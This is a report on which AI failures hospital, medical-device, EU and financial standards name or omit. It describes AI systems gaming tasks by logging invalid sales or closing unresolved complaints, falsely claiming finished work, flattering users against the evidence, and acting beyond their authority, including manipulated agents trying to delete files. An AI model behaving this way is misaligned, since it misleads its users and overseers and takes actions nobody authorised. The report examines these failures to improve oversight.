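# Which AI failure modes sector standards leave out, and why

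## What counts as a sector standard, and which AI failures are in question?

A sector standard for artificial intelligence is a document that sets out how organisations in one sector, such as hospitals, banks or employers, should manage AI. Some are law and some are advice. Most list risks such as biased results, leaks of personal data, wrong answers, and staff who trust the machine too much. Researchers in AI alignment, the field that studies how to make AI systems do what people intend, list rather different risks, four of which bear on ordinary workplaces. A model can tell users what they want to hear (sycophancy), earn a good score without doing the job (specification gaming), or create a false belief that helps it meet its objective (deceptive output). A model that acts through tools can also do more than its user authorised (agentic overreach). Whether sector standards leave these failures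 out depends first on which documents count as standards and on what it takes for a document to cover a failure.

### From statute to voluntary framework

Statutes bind everyone within their scope. A 2021 New York City law requires a yearly independent audit of automated hiring tools used there, according to *Automated Decision Systems and Frontier Models* (2025), a background paper for state legislators from the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. Colorado's statute covers more than one sector. It requires companies to tell people when they use automated technology to make consequential decisions about them, though *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law*, from the privacy advocacy group EPIC, points out that many industries are exempt and that only the attorney general can enforce the law. Statutes can also change. The governor signed Colorado's in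 May 2026, weeks before the 2024 act it replaced was due to start, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027, as the law firm Morrison Foerster (2026) reported.

A regulator's rule also has the force of law, but an agency writes it under powers that a statute grants. The privacy and security rules under HIPAA, the US health-data law, are an example. They apply to patient data in a hospital's AI tools as they do elsewhere in the hospital.

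Supervisory guidance is weaker, because it tells firms what a regulator considers good practice without making it a rule. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), which the US national bank regulator issued jointly with the Federal Reserve and the deposit insurer, explicitly states that a bank will not face supervisory criticism for ignoring the guidance.

Accreditation guidance comes from a body that inspects and certifies organisations. The best-known such body for US hospitals is the Joint Commission, which published *The Responsible Use of AI in Healthcare (RUAIH)* in September 2025 with the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), a nonprofit founded by clinicians. The guidance addresses deployers, the organisations that use AI systems, and expressly does not direct developers, the organisations that build them. A voluntary certification followed in June 2026. Healthcare Innovation's *CHAI Releases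 AI Governance Playbooks; Joint Commission Launches Certification* notes that it assesses a hospital's governance, monitoring and training but does not certify any AI product.

The last category is voluntary frameworks. The usual American example is the AI Risk Management Framework from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It is a general AI standard, written for all sectors, but sector bodies borrow from it.

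### How a voluntary list decides what gets tested

A document's practical effect matters more than its formal status when asking which AI failures anyone tests for, and even a non-binding list can have considerable effect. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) instead uses the tidier method of sorting documents by formal status, and treats supervisory statements as soft law whatever their practical effect.

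One way a standard gains force is through the law itself. Texas gives companies a defence against penalties from its attorney general if they substantially comply with NIST's profile for generative AI or another recognised risk framework, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2025). The European Union has a similar arrangement. Technical standards there are voluntary, but a company that follows one cited in the EU's Official Journal can claim a presumption of conformity with the matching legal requirement. According to *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union* (2026), the presumption shifts the burden of evidence without removing the duty to comply.

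Courts are less predictable. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) describes the American duty of care as relying heavily on industry standards and established practice, but it also cites a 1932 tugboat case as precedent for judges to put reasonable measures above common practice. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) is more sceptical, arguing that certification will almost never settle a negligence case alone because courts weigh the cost of each further precaution against its benefit. A hospital that followed the list therefore has useful evidence but no immunity, unless a legislature has made following the list a defence. The same paper warns that such legislation can lock a premature standard into law.

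Purchasing is probably the more common route. The Joint Commission and CHAI advise hospitals to ask vendors how they tested a tool for its intended use and how they evaluated relevant biases. A vendor who expects those questions will prepare answers to them. When the partnership began, the Joint Commission (2025) spoke of bringing AI guidance to over 80 percent of US healthcare organisations and programs, so many buyers would be asking the same questions. Audits work in much the same way. After New York City passed its hiring law, firms formed specifically to audit automated decision tools, and an auditor sells the tests that clients need. A hospital or an employer can still test for a failure that no list mentions, but it would have to think of that failure unprompted and pay for the testing alone.

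### Four failures and the risks they resemble

**Sycophancy** is a model's tendency to agree with or please the user at the expense of accuracy. Suppose a doctor writes that a patient's chest pain is surely reflux and asks an AI assistant to confirm. The assistant agrees, though it would have raised a possible heart problem if the doctor had only described the symptoms. *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (2026) sets three conditions: the user gives a cue that invites alignment, the response moves toward the cue, and the move sacrifices epistemic integrity, roughly the independent judgement and correction that the user needed. Warmth or agreement alone does not meet this definition, but the answer need not be false. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) defines sycophantic agreement more strictly, counting only cases where the user's claim is wrong and the model answers a neutral version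 of the question correctly. This rules out errors the model makes because it doesn't know the answer.

The more common worry is overreliance, also known as automation bias, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines as a tendency of users to lean too heavily on automated outputs while discounting contradictory information. Sycophancy is the model's tendency to agree with the user. Each makes the other worse, since a doctor has least reason to check an answer that matches her own. But training staff to double-check doesn't make the model less sycophantic, and staff can still accept wrong answers from a model that isn't sycophantic.

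**Specification gaming** means scoring well on the stated objective without doing what the designers intended. When the objective is a training reward, researchers call it reward hacking. For example, a bank might judge its customer-service agent by customer ratings, and the agent might raise its ratings without improving service by sending the rating link to cheerful customers but not to angry ones. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) describes a test much like this at an invented startup, and another in which a model could reach its sales quota only by logging invalid sales. The paper defines specification gaming as an action that developers or users did not intend and that scores highly on the evaluation. Every frontier model tested gamed its task at least some of the time in most of the eight settings.

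Poor accuracy is a different fault from specification gaming, as two hospital cases in the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee's paper show. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted a sepsis-prediction tool that had done well in internal tests, but a 2021 study found that it missed two-thirds of cases. A test on local patients exposes this kind of fault. In the other case, a project used data on 15,000 pneumonia patients, and one of the most accurate models the hospital trained recommended outpatient treatment for asthmatics. Asthmatics did die less often of pneumonia, but only because hospitals automatically gave them extra care. The committee classes this as a spurious correlation, and it is a borderline case of specification gaming because the model exploited no loophole. It still shows why an accuracy test is not enough, since this model would have passed one.

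A **deceptive output** creates a false belief in a way that serves the model's objective, unlike an honest error. For example, a recruiter asks an AI assistant to screen 200 applications by noon. The assistant reads 120 but reports that it has screened all 200, and the task is marked complete. A **hallucination** is false or invented content that a model presents as fact, such as a degree that a candidate never took. Both leave the recruiter with a false belief, but the invented degree doesn't help get the task marked complete.

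The word "deceptive" suggests intent, and the definition does without it. Chen, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *AI Deception*, require three things of a deceptive signal:

- the receiver's resulting action brings the system an actual or potential gain;
- that action is rational given what the receiver now believes;
- the belief departs from the system's own.

They then grade false content by how strategic it is. A model that invents a citation because it has no access to the real one has made an error, even if the citation happens to impress the user. False content counts as deception when the pattern recurs reliably, becomes more likely as its benefit grows, and measurably changes what people do.

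*From Hallucination to Scheming* (2026) instead puts hallucination and strategic deception in a single taxonomy, under which a standard with a paragraph on hallucination would already partly cover deception. Separating the two seems more useful for reading standards, because the remedies differ. Chen and colleagues recommend better data and calibration for hallucination, and adversarial testing and causal analysis for deception.

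*From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (Shkolnikov, 2026) also cautions that a deceptive-looking output proves little about what happens inside the model. A system that flips one coin to decide whether to trade on insider information, and another to decide whether to admit it, will trade and deny it a quarter of the time. This looks exactly like a lie, even though the denial doesn't depend on the trade. A standard for recruiters or banks can leave open what happens inside the model. It names deception if it describes outputs that mislead people in the service of an objective.

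**Agentic overreach** occurs when an AI agent, a system that plans and carries out actions through tools or connected systems, acts beyond the scope or authority its user gave it. For example, a clinic asks an agent to find free slots for a patient's scan, and the agent books a slot and cancels another appointment to make room. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) distinguishes action overreach, such as phoning an airport when the task included no call, from data overreach, such as reading someone's bank activity to help with a travel budget.

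*Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives a more formal definition. An action is overeager if it falls outside what the prompt explicitly or implicitly authorises, and either changes something or reads a location that the researchers had marked as sensitive. Most of the difficulty is in deciding what a prompt implicitly authorises. In paired tests of the coding agent Claude Code, the overeager rate was 0.0% when the prompt spelled out the permitted scope and 17.1% when the researchers removed that statement, which real users rarely include.

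Overreach resembles a security breach, in which someone gets into a system or takes data without permission, but it needs no attacker. Qu and colleagues call it an authorization problem and distinguish it from prompt injection, where an attacker plants instructions in material the agent reads, and from an agent's escape from its sandbox. The clinic's agent used a login that the clinic had given it, so encryption and passwords, which keep out people without access, would not have stopped it.

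The four failures overlap. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues treat sycophancy as a form of specification gaming, while Chen and colleagues list it as a form of deception. Here, a passage in a standard counts toward a failure only if it describes that failure's own pattern, so a warning about bad reward functions does not also count as a warning about sycophancy.

### Named, covered indirectly or absent

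Three codes describe how a standard treats a failure. The standard *names* the failure if it describes the failure, whatever term it uses. It *covers the failure indirectly* if it requires a control that might catch it. For example, a rule that a person must approve every payment might stop an overreaching agent, even if the rule was meant to prevent fraud. If the standard does neither, the failure is *absent*.

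The code *named* covers a failure described under any word, because sector bodies seldom use the vocabulary of alignment research. Ruppert's *Emerging Trend in GenAI*, written for FINRA, the body that oversees US brokerage firms, warns that "misaligned or poorly designed reward functions" could lead an agent to optimise decisions in ways that hurt investors. The piece never uses the terms "specification gaming" or "reward hacking", so a keyword search for them would wrongly record the failure as absent. A reader who knows how the failure works would recognise it, so it is coded *named*.

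Keywords can also suggest that a standard covers an AI failure when it doesn't. A bank standard may use the word "deceptive" often, but only about criminals who use cloned voices. In such cases, as Shkolnikov observes, the human has the deceptive objective. Similarly, "unauthorised access" in a hospital document usually means access by an intruder.

The coding still involves some judgement. *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models* (Batzner, Stocker and colleagues, 2025) found that even researchers have difficulty telling sycophantic responses from related concepts, so a vague sentence in a standard could be coded as covering sycophancy or not. *Covered indirectly* is also a generous code, because almost any duty to monitor a system might catch almost any failure. The code records only that a control exists, with no evidence that it works.

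The choice of documents matters at least as much as the coding. The banking agencies' guidance of April 2026 excludes generative and agentic AI as "novel and rapidly evolving". Someone who read only that guidance might conclude that American finance had nothing to offer on agents, but FINRA's piece does address them. The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell also points out that the excluded tools still fall under the risk-management expectations that apply to banks in general, so the exclusion leaves less of a gap than it appears to. A failure mode missing from a document that excludes the technology is therefore weaker evidence of neglect than one missing from a document that claims to cover it.

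Naming a risk doesn't oblige anyone to test for it. FINRA's piece creates no new requirements, though existing rules still apply to firms that use AI. Binding law can require little more. Article 14(4)(b) of the EU's AI Act names automation bias, and *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) quotes its requirement that providers enable the people who oversee a system "to remain aware" of the tendency to over-rely on it. The clause doesn't require anyone to measure how often this over-reliance happens.

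## Which risks do health AI standards name?

The main AI guidance for US hospitals, from the Joint Commission and CHAI, names none of the four failures, even though it covers almost every kind of AI a hospital might use. It defines health AI tools to include both generative and predictive systems, with uses ranging from diagnosis and treatment planning to scheduling, patient messages, billing codes and prior authorization, in which an insurer approves care in advance. Unlike the banking agencies' 2026 guidance, it does not exclude generative or agentic AI, which makes its omissions more significant.

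### The hospital guidance of September 2025

The background section of the guidance first lists AI errors, which can arise from algorithmic bias, inaccurate data or "unforeseen interactions within the healthcare environment" and can lead to misdiagnosis and wrong treatment. It then lists the difficulty of understanding how a "black box" reaches its answers, breaches of patient data, and uses of that data that patients did not expect, such as commercial ones. It also warns that staff may misuse tools because training lags behind the technology, and that overreliance could diminish human judgement. Even a tool that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has approved can disrupt established routines and cause errors when a hospital installs it. The guidance never mentions hallucination, even though it covers generative tools.

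The recommendations come under seven headings:

- AI policies and governance structures: a formal system for overseeing AI, led by someone with technical expertise, with regular reports to the hospital's board.
- Patient privacy and transparency: policies on access to data, and notice to patients, "when appropriate", that AI directly affects their care.
- Data security and data use protections: encryption, access controls, security assessments, a plan for breaches, and contracts that limit what vendors may do with data.
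- Ongoing quality monitoring: questions to vendors before purchase, then regular local checks of how the tool performs.
- Voluntary, blinded reporting of AI safety-related events: confidential reports to an independent organisation that can share the lessons.
- Risk and bias assessment: a process for finding and documenting risks and biases, before deployment and after it.
- Education and training: role-specific instruction in each tool and its limits.

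The fourth and fifth headings matter most for the coding because they contain the controls most likely to reveal an unlisted failure. Under monitoring, hospitals should validate tools regularly, compare outputs with known parameters and assess outcomes relevant to the use. Tools closer to patient care need more frequent checks, so those that inform clinical decisions should be checked more often than those that help with administration or documentation. This makes sense for accuracy but is less obviously right for agents, since a hospital might first let software act on its own in scheduling and billing.

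The guidance gives three examples of a reportable AI event: unsafe recommendations, a major drop in performance after an update, and biased outputs. Hospitals can report near misses as well as harm. If an AI assistant agreed with a doctor's mistaken theory and someone noticed in time, the hospital could report this as an unsafe recommendation. But the report would probably not show that the doctor's phrasing had produced the answer unless someone included the prompt.

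Nothing in the guidance is compulsory. If its recommended controls count as required ones, the coding is as follows.

| Failure | Nearest passage in the guidance | What the passage leaves out | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | Overreliance could diminish human judgement | A model that shifts its answer toward the user's view | Covered indirectly, by reports of unsafe recommendations |
| Specification gaming | Hospitals should assess outcomes relevant to the use | A tool that scores well without doing the job | Covered indirectly, by the same outcome checks |
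| Deceptive output | Hospitals should compare outputs with known parameters | A false report that helps the tool complete its task | Covered indirectly, by the same comparison |
| Agentic overreach | Only authorised personnel should have access to sensitive data | A tool that misuses access the hospital gave it | Covered indirectly, by audits of access logs |

The overreliance passage comes closest to describing one of the four. But the harm that the Joint Commission and CHAI attach to overreliance is "depersonalized care and potential ethical dilemmas", and they don't mention wrong answers that nobody catches. They also hope for an environment in which human judgement and AI tools "complement each other". This works best when the two are independent, like a second opinion from a colleague who hasn't heard the first. A sycophantic model isn't independent, because the doctor's judgement influences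 its answer, and a warning to keep using human judgement doesn't address that.

"Bias" could also cover sycophancy, a tendency to agree with the user, because the guidance says bias can come from a model's design, its training or the way people use it. But its worked example is a tool developed on younger, healthy patients that performs poorly for older ones, and it recommends representative datasets and tests on the populations a hospital serves. A hospital that followed this advice would compare groups of patients, but would have no reason to ask the same question twice, once neutrally and once with the doctor's opinion attached.

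The Joint Commission and CHAI also state that the guidance is "not intended to direct the development of AI tools" or to validate whether they work. This is a fair reason to leave out a model's tendency to please or to chase a score, which developers shape largely in training that a hospital can't redo. It is a weaker reason to leave out agentic overreach, since the hospital decides which systems an agent can log into and which actions need approval. A hospital can also ask about tendencies it can't change. The guidance tells hospitals to request information from vendors on "known risks, biases, and limitations", and a vendor could reply with a measured rate of sycophancy, but nothing in the document would prompt a hospital to ask for one.

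### What followed in 2026

CHAI published its governance playbooks on May 27, 2026. They are public and voluntary for hospitals. CHAI (2026) describes them as baseline controls, with examples and tools, that each organisation should interpret in its own context. The playbooks cover eight areas: AI policy, organisational structures, resources, lifecycle management, risk and impact assessment, data management, third-party management, and training and feedback.

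CHAI's *AI Governance in Community Health* (2026), a presentation for community health centres, outlines each playbook. Risk and impact assessment includes screening for algorithmic bias, evaluating risks to patient safety, reviewing privacy and security, analysing effects on equity, and sorting tools into risk tiers. Lifecycle management includes review before deployment, performance monitoring, incident response and clinicians' ability to override a tool. The outline names none of the four failures, but its monitoring and incident controls place all four under *covered indirectly*. That code is provisional for agentic overreach, because the full risk playbook is the natural place for a passage on agents and the presentation only outlines it.

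The presentation also describes CHAI's Risk Categorization Tool, which hospitals use to rate an AI system low, medium or high on a series of "risk modifiers". Eleven concern patient safety, including how near the system is to the patient, how vulnerable the patients are, how hard its output is to monitor, and how much time staff would have to intervene if the output were wrong. Another eight concern data and technology, including security vulnerabilities and the quality of training data. Nearly all the modifiers measure how much damage an error could do or how well the hospital could detect it, and few concern the form the error might take. A hospital could therefore correctly rate a system as high-risk without knowing that it should test for sycophancy.

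One of the modifiers is "human in the loop". A system is low-risk if a relevant expert always reviews its output before anyone acts, medium if review is optional, and high if no provider reviews the output first. An assistant that advises doctors would score low on this modifier but high for its closeness to patient care. The rating relies on the expert's review to catch errors, which is a reasonable assumption for random errors but a poor one for sycophancy, where the errors match what the expert already believes.

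CHAI's own worked example comes close to covering agentic overreach, but it has no entry for actions outside the task. It describes a chatbot for primary care clinics that books and reschedules appointments and connects to patients' electronic records, and it specifies that a human confirms each appointment "once scheduled". This helps protect against wrong bookings. But if the chatbot cancelled another patient's visit to free a slot, the person confirming the new appointment might see nothing wrong.

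Version 3 of the tool, which CHAI (2026) presented on September 2, 2026, comes with a document that maps its modifiers to NIST's AI Risk Management Framework and the EU's AI Act. The tool is meant for initial sorting before deployment and does not replace a full risk assessment. CHAI's working group has now turned to risk mitigation, with assessment and monitoring to follow. Named failures would fit better in those later stages, because choosing a mitigation requires knowing what could go wrong.

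The voluntary certification began in June 2026. CHAI's *Governance Playbook Spotlight* (2026) says the playbooks directly informed it. Its standards cover five areas: governance; data management; risk and bias reduction; monitoring and validation of safety and performance; and transparency, education and training. Any healthcare organisation may apply, including those the Joint Commission does not accredit (Fierce Healthcare, *Joint Commission launches voluntary AI certification program for healthcare organizations*). Hackensack Meridian Health was the first to earn it (Hughes, *Hackensack Meridian Health first to earn Joint Commission’s responsible health AI certification*, August 4, 2026).

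None of the five areas names any of the four failures. Overreach is again the nearest match. Digital Health Insights' *Joint Commission launches responsible AI use certification* (2026) gives written policies on permitted and prohibited uses of AI tools as an example of what reviewers may look for. Such a policy covers how staff may use a tool, though a hospital could choose to add limits on what the tool may do with its access to hospital systems. All four failures are *covered indirectly*, because the certification requires hospitals to monitor the safety and performance of their tools, and that monitoring might catch any of them.

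Two newer schemes extend the same approach. ECRI, a nonprofit that studies patient safety, opened its reporting network to AI errors in August 2026 (Taylor, 2026, *ECRI expands reporting network to AI errors*). This gives hospitals the kind of outside body that the Joint Commission and CHAI had recommended for event reports. The American College of Radiology has announced an accreditation programme that will evaluate how radiology facilities govern, deploy and monitor AI, starting with ten pilot sites in 2027 (Jeffries, 2026, *ACR launches world’s 1st AI accreditation program for radiology facilities*).

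### Criticism of the hospital guidance

Published criticism has mostly been about cost and vagueness. In *New Guidance on Responsible Use of AI*, published in JAMA, the legal scholars Palmieri, Robertson and Cohen discuss the advice that patients should be told about AI "when appropriate" and give consent "where and when relevant". They argue that the words "appropriate" and "relevant" leave the hard questions unanswered. Physicians don't normally ask for consent to each device they use, such as a particular scalpel, so it is unclear whether every radiology report now needs a disclaimer.

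Palmieri and colleagues' larger complaint concerns small hospitals. Nearly two-thirds of US hospitals have fewer than 100 beds, and a small community hospital is more likely to buy a finished product and trust the vendor's assurances. Among hospitals that use AI, 61% had validated a model's accuracy locally and only 44% had checked for bias with their own data. Courts may treat the guidance as evidence of what reasonable care requires, which would put hospitals that can't afford to comply in a difficult position. Palmieri and colleagues also question why thousands of organisations should each repeat the same work. Hospitals can rely on state licensing instead of assessing every physician's competence from scratch, but no licensing agency exists for AI.

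If anything, these objections are reasons not to add risks to the guidance, since each additional failure to test for would add to the burden on a 50-bed hospital. The objection about duplicated work applies especially to the four failures. Accuracy and bias depend on local patients, so there is a good case for testing them locally. But whether a model gives way to a confident doctor depends much more on the model and how the vendor has set it up, so one competent laboratory could test that for many hospitals. CHAI proposed a network of private assurance laboratories to vet algorithms, but Palmieri and colleagues report that the Trump administration opposes the idea because it is concerned that an industry-heavy coalition could entrench dominant vendors.

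The Joint Commission has addressed the point about cost, though not in reply to the JAMA article. Its chief nursing executive, Ken Grubbs, told Healthcare Dive in an interview about the certification that the organisation had tried not to be too prescriptive and had changed the requirements after asking healthcare organisations how much work they would involve. William Walders, its chief digital and information officer, gave the example of an early version that specified in more detail who should sit on a governance body, until the drafters considered clinics where the chief operating officer also fixes the boiler. Hospitals also decide which tools need oversight, and Walders would include a CT scanner but not a washing machine with AI in it.

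The Joint Commission kept its standards loose for the sake of small hospitals. That is sensible for a clinic in rural Oklahoma, but it makes the problem of vagueness worse. A well-informed hospital can add sycophancy tests or limits on agents under "monitoring" or "risk", but a hospital that hasn't heard of these failures can meet the same standards without them, and small hospitals are the least likely to have heard.

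### The FDA's documents on AI devices

The FDA regulates medical devices, so it can require things of developers that the Joint Commission can't. But US law excludes software for administrative support, such as appointment scheduling, from the definition of a device, which puts many hospital agents outside the agency's remit. Palmieri and colleagues add that the FDA has chosen to focus its enforcement on automated AI with no physician in the loop. That is a defensible use of a small budget, but it means the agency gives the least attention to tools that advise doctors. In a hospital, those tools have the most opportunity to give a doctor the answer she wants.

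The FDA's recent documents on devices in general concentrate on performance. In draft guidance issued in January 2025, the agency asks manufacturers of AI-enabled devices for evidence on validation, bias and transparency over the life of the product. In September 2025 it requested comment on how to measure such devices in the field, including how to detect "performance drift", a decline as inputs or conditions change. But a model can be sycophantic from its first day of use and stay equally so for years, and monitoring for drift would not detect this.

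On August 18, 2026, the FDA (2026) issued a separate discussion paper on generative AI, asking for views on risk assessment, evaluation before sale and monitoring afterwards. The paper is an early step and creates no requirements. It had drawn more than 500 comments by the time RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists, published its report *GenAI*.

According to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), the FDA's framework would rate each generative AI device on how independently it acts and how consequential an incorrect output would be. The business federation supports this approach but wants it refined, and notes that such devices range from information tools for patients to systems that can initiate clinical orders.

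The independence axis is related to agentic overreach but doesn't describe it. Independence is how much a device may do on its own, and overreach is acting beyond that limit. A system that the hospital has authorised to order blood tests is fairly independent, but it stays within its authority as long as it orders only blood tests. A less independent system, which should only draft orders for a doctor to sign, would overreach if it sent one. The axis would rightly rank the first system as riskier, but a ranking based on intended use can't show which system is more likely to exceed its role. On the axes alone, agentic overreach is *covered indirectly* at most, because a higher ranking could bring closer scrutiny. The same is true of the other three failures.

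PYMNTS's *FDA Weighs Clinician-Style Tests for Generative AI Medical Devices* (2026) reports that the FDA is also considering competence tests, in which some devices might have to show they can perform their intended clinical tasks, much as clinicians do. Whether these tests would reveal sycophancy depends on how the FDA words the questions. A model that gives way only when a user asserts something false would pass an ordinary exam. Adding a senior doctor's confident but mistaken opinion to some of the questions would make it fail, and would take little extra work.

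The paper also raises a way for the FDA to learn about the general-purpose models inside medical products. Morrison Foerster's *4 questions about the FDA’s approach to generative AI* (2026) explains that developers of these foundation models could voluntarily file information that the agency would keep confidential. Under a similar system for drugs, the maker of a gel capsule can tell the FDA what is in it without telling the company that fills it. Such a file could give the regulator test results on sycophancy or reward hacking, but device makers and hospitals, which rarely see such results, still wouldn't have access to them.

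### The World Health Organization and the EU

In January 2024, the World Health Organization published guidance on large multi-modal models, which are generative systems that can take in several kinds of data, such as text and images. The guidance is non-binding advice to governments, developers and healthcare providers. In announcing it, the WHO warned of false, inaccurate, biased or incomplete statements, poor training data, unequal access to the best models and weak cybersecurity. It also warned of automation bias, in which people overlook errors they would otherwise have caught or improperly leave difficult choices to the model. This describes overreliance better than the American hospital guidance does, because it includes missed errors, but it still omits the model's own part in the problem, which is agreeing with the person who should be checking it. None of the risks in the announcement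 is one of the four failures. However, the WHO recommends that governments require independent audits after release when a model is used on a large scale. Such audits could catch any of the four failures, so the code is again *covered indirectly*.

The most important document for AI medical devices in Europe is the EU's AI Act, a law that applies across sectors. It classes an AI medical device as high-risk when the EU's device rules require an outside body to assess it. Its article on human oversight, which contains the clause on automation bias, also requires that the people overseeing a system can disregard or reverse its output and stop it. People who can stop a system can limit agentic overreach, at least when they are watching, so that failure is *covered indirectly*. The automation-bias clause has the same gap as the WHO's warning. The Act has been in force since August 2024, but its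 requirements for high-risk medical devices do not apply yet.

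## Which risks do finance AI standards name?

Finance documents name two of the four failures, agentic overreach and specification gaming. FINRA (2025) lists both among the agent risks it published for US brokerage firms. The Financial Stability Board (FSB), an international body of financial authorities, also includes both in the guidance it finalised in October 2026, though it describes specification gaming more vaguely. Neither FINRA's chapter on generative AI nor the FSB's 12 recommended practices mention sycophancy or deceptive outputs. The US banking agencies' guidance on models doesn't cover them either, because it excludes generative and agentic AI.

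Other finance documents might name risks that the ones coded here omit. The coding does not cover the Financial Services AI Risk Management Framework of February 2026, which has 230 control objectives and a companion AI Lexicon. A single objective about leading prompts in that framework would change the answer on sycophancy. The coding also excludes the Monetary Authority of Singapore's guidelines and the 2026 supervisory toolkit from IOSCO, the international organisation of securities regulators.

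### FINRA's list of agent risks

Every year FINRA tells brokerage firms what its examiners have found and which practices seem to work. The 2026 report has a new chapter on generative AI. The report's list of AI agent risks is only advice, but FINRA's Rule 3110 is binding and requires each firm to have a reasonably designed supervisory system tailored to its business, whatever technology it uses. A firm whose agent placed trades that nobody had asked for would presumably still have to explain how it had supervised the agent.

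FINRA lists seven risks of AI agents:

- Autonomy: agents may act without a person validating or approving what they do.
- Scope and authority: agents may go beyond "the user's actual or intended scope and authority".
- Auditability and transparency: complicated reasoning over many steps can make outcomes hard to trace or explain.
- Data sensitivity: agents may unintentionally store, explore, disclose or misuse sensitive or proprietary information.
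- Domain knowledge: a general-purpose agent may not know the industry well enough to carry out complex tasks consistently.
- Rewards and reinforcement: a misaligned or badly designed reward function could lead an agent to decisions that harm investors, firms or markets.
- Unique risks of generative AI: bias, hallucination and privacy problems apply to agents too.

FINRA's item on scope and authority describes agentic overreach almost word for word. The word "intended" is important because it covers actions that an agent has permission to take but that its user didn't intend. Suppose a broker asks an agent to draft a proposal for rebalancing a client's portfolio and gives it a login that can also place trades. If the agent places the trades, it stays within the login's permissions but goes beyond what the broker intended, so FINRA's description fits. The hospital guidance from the Joint Commission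 and CHAI relies on access controls and doesn't describe this case.

FINRA also lists autonomy separately from scope, a distinction with no counterpart in the FDA's proposed scale for medical devices. Its item on data sensitivity adds another form of overreach, since an agent that "explores" sensitive files may be reading more than its task needs, even if it changes nothing.

The item on rewards in FINRA's list describes specification gaming. It names a badly designed reward as the cause and harm to investors or markets as the result, but it doesn't mention that the agent appears to be doing well, which makes the failure hard to notice. For example, a brokerage might judge a complaints agent by how many cases it closes. If the agent closes cases without resolving them, the monthly figures improve. A compliance officer who had read FINRA's list would know that reward functions can go wrong,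 but might think this concerns only the company that trained the model. However, the brokerage chose the measure, and an agent told to maximise it can game it regardless of what happened in training.

### What FINRA suggests doing about them

After the risks, FINRA lists four things that firms may wish to consider: how to monitor an agent's access to systems and handling of data, where to put a human in the loop, how to track the agent's actions and decisions, and how to set guardrails that restrict its behaviour. These are well suited to overreach, because a firm that worked through them would have to decide which systems its rebalancing agent could reach and whether the agent could trade without approval. But FINRA leaves those decisions to the firm and suggests no test of whether an agent stays within its scope when nothing stops it from leaving.

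Specification gaming gets less coverage. Tracking the complaints agent's actions would produce a record of the cases it closed, and someone who read it might notice the problem. But none of the four considerations involves comparing an agent's score with a separate measure of whether it did the job, such as calls to a sample of the customers whose complaints it closed.

The chapter's advice on generative AI in general is a little more concrete. FINRA recommends robust testing and suggests covering privacy, integrity, reliability and accuracy. For monitoring, firms might store prompts and outputs, track which model version they used and when, and have people regularly check outputs for errors or bias. This advice would also apply to agents, but none of it is specific to either of the two failures FINRA names.

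The new chapter, unlike others in the report, also has no examination findings. In the chapter on manipulative trading, for example, FINRA reports that some firms set surveillance thresholds too high or too low to identify meaningful activity, or did not review alerts in time. The agent list instead describes what could go wrong. FINRA had found that firms were starting with efficiency gains in internal work, and that they most commonly used generative AI to summarise documents and extract information from them. It therefore named overreach and bad rewards without waiting for a published record of brokerage agents causing harm.

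Elsewhere in the report, FINRA uses "deceptive" to describe phishing messages and investment scams, not a model's outputs. Its cybersecurity chapter comes closer to describing an AI failure when it discusses "insider threats", meaning employees who "purposely or inadvertently" use their access to cause harm. An agent that misuses a login the firm gave it looks much like an inadvertent insider threat. But the category covers only employees, and the FSB changed its advice in 2026 on whether firms should think of agents as employees.

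### The Financial Stability Board's guidance

The FSB coordinates the work of national financial authorities and international standard-setters, but its decisions are not binding. It issued draft guidance on AI in June 2026 and the final version on October 15. The draft, *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), offers a "menu" of practices for all types of financial institutions and expressly avoids setting an international standard. In its analysis of the draft, *The FSB’s Sound Practices for Responsible AI Adoption* (2026), the law firm Skadden nevertheless considers the practices likely to influence supervisors and advises institutions to compare their own governance with them.

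DIGIT's *12 Steps to Safer AI Adoption in Financial Services* (2026) lists the practices in the final version. Four apply to the whole organisation: strategic direction, accountability, risk management and the ability to adapt. The other eight apply to particular AI systems: risk assessment, choice of technology, data, explainability, performance, human oversight, cybersecurity and outside suppliers. Like the headings of CHAI's playbooks, these 12 headings are kinds of control, and AI failures are named only in the text around them.

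Both the draft and final versions of the FSB's report warn of overreach. The Standard's *Global watchdog calls for tighter controls on agentic AI in finance* reported that the draft warned of unauthorised or illegal actions and of agents that stray from a firm's intentions before staff notice or can intervene. DIGIT reported that the final version also warns that autonomous systems could take unauthorised actions. Overreach is coded as *named* because an agent straying from the firm's intentions, with no attacker involved, is the failure itself.

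The FSB also says firms should set clear, risk-based triggers for when an agent must seek human approval, according to The Express Tribune's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI* (2026), a Reuters story. For example, a bank might let an agent pay invoices from known suppliers up to a fixed sum, but require a person to approve any payment to a new one. Setting triggers goes further than FINRA's suggestion that firms consider where to put a human in the loop, because firms have to write down the conditions in advance. The control is voluntary, though, and firms still have to think of the right conditions.

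The final report describes a test in which a large life insurer found that its agents could be manipulated into trying to reach systems they weren't authorised to use, and one tried to delete data files, according to DIGIT. This is useful evidence about what agents will attempt, but because someone had manipulated them, it is closer to a security test than a test for overreach. The insurer could adapt it fairly easily by giving the agents an ordinary task and more access than they need, without manipulating them, and recording what they access. The case study shows one firm's experience and doesn't require others to run any test.

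### From "synthetic employees" to unexpected goals

The FSB added its wording on specification gaming to the final version after the consultation. The draft had recommended that institutions treat AI as "synthetic employees". The Express Tribune reports that the FSB removed this recommendation and told firms to recognise that agents "may interpret pre-defined goals in unexpected ways".

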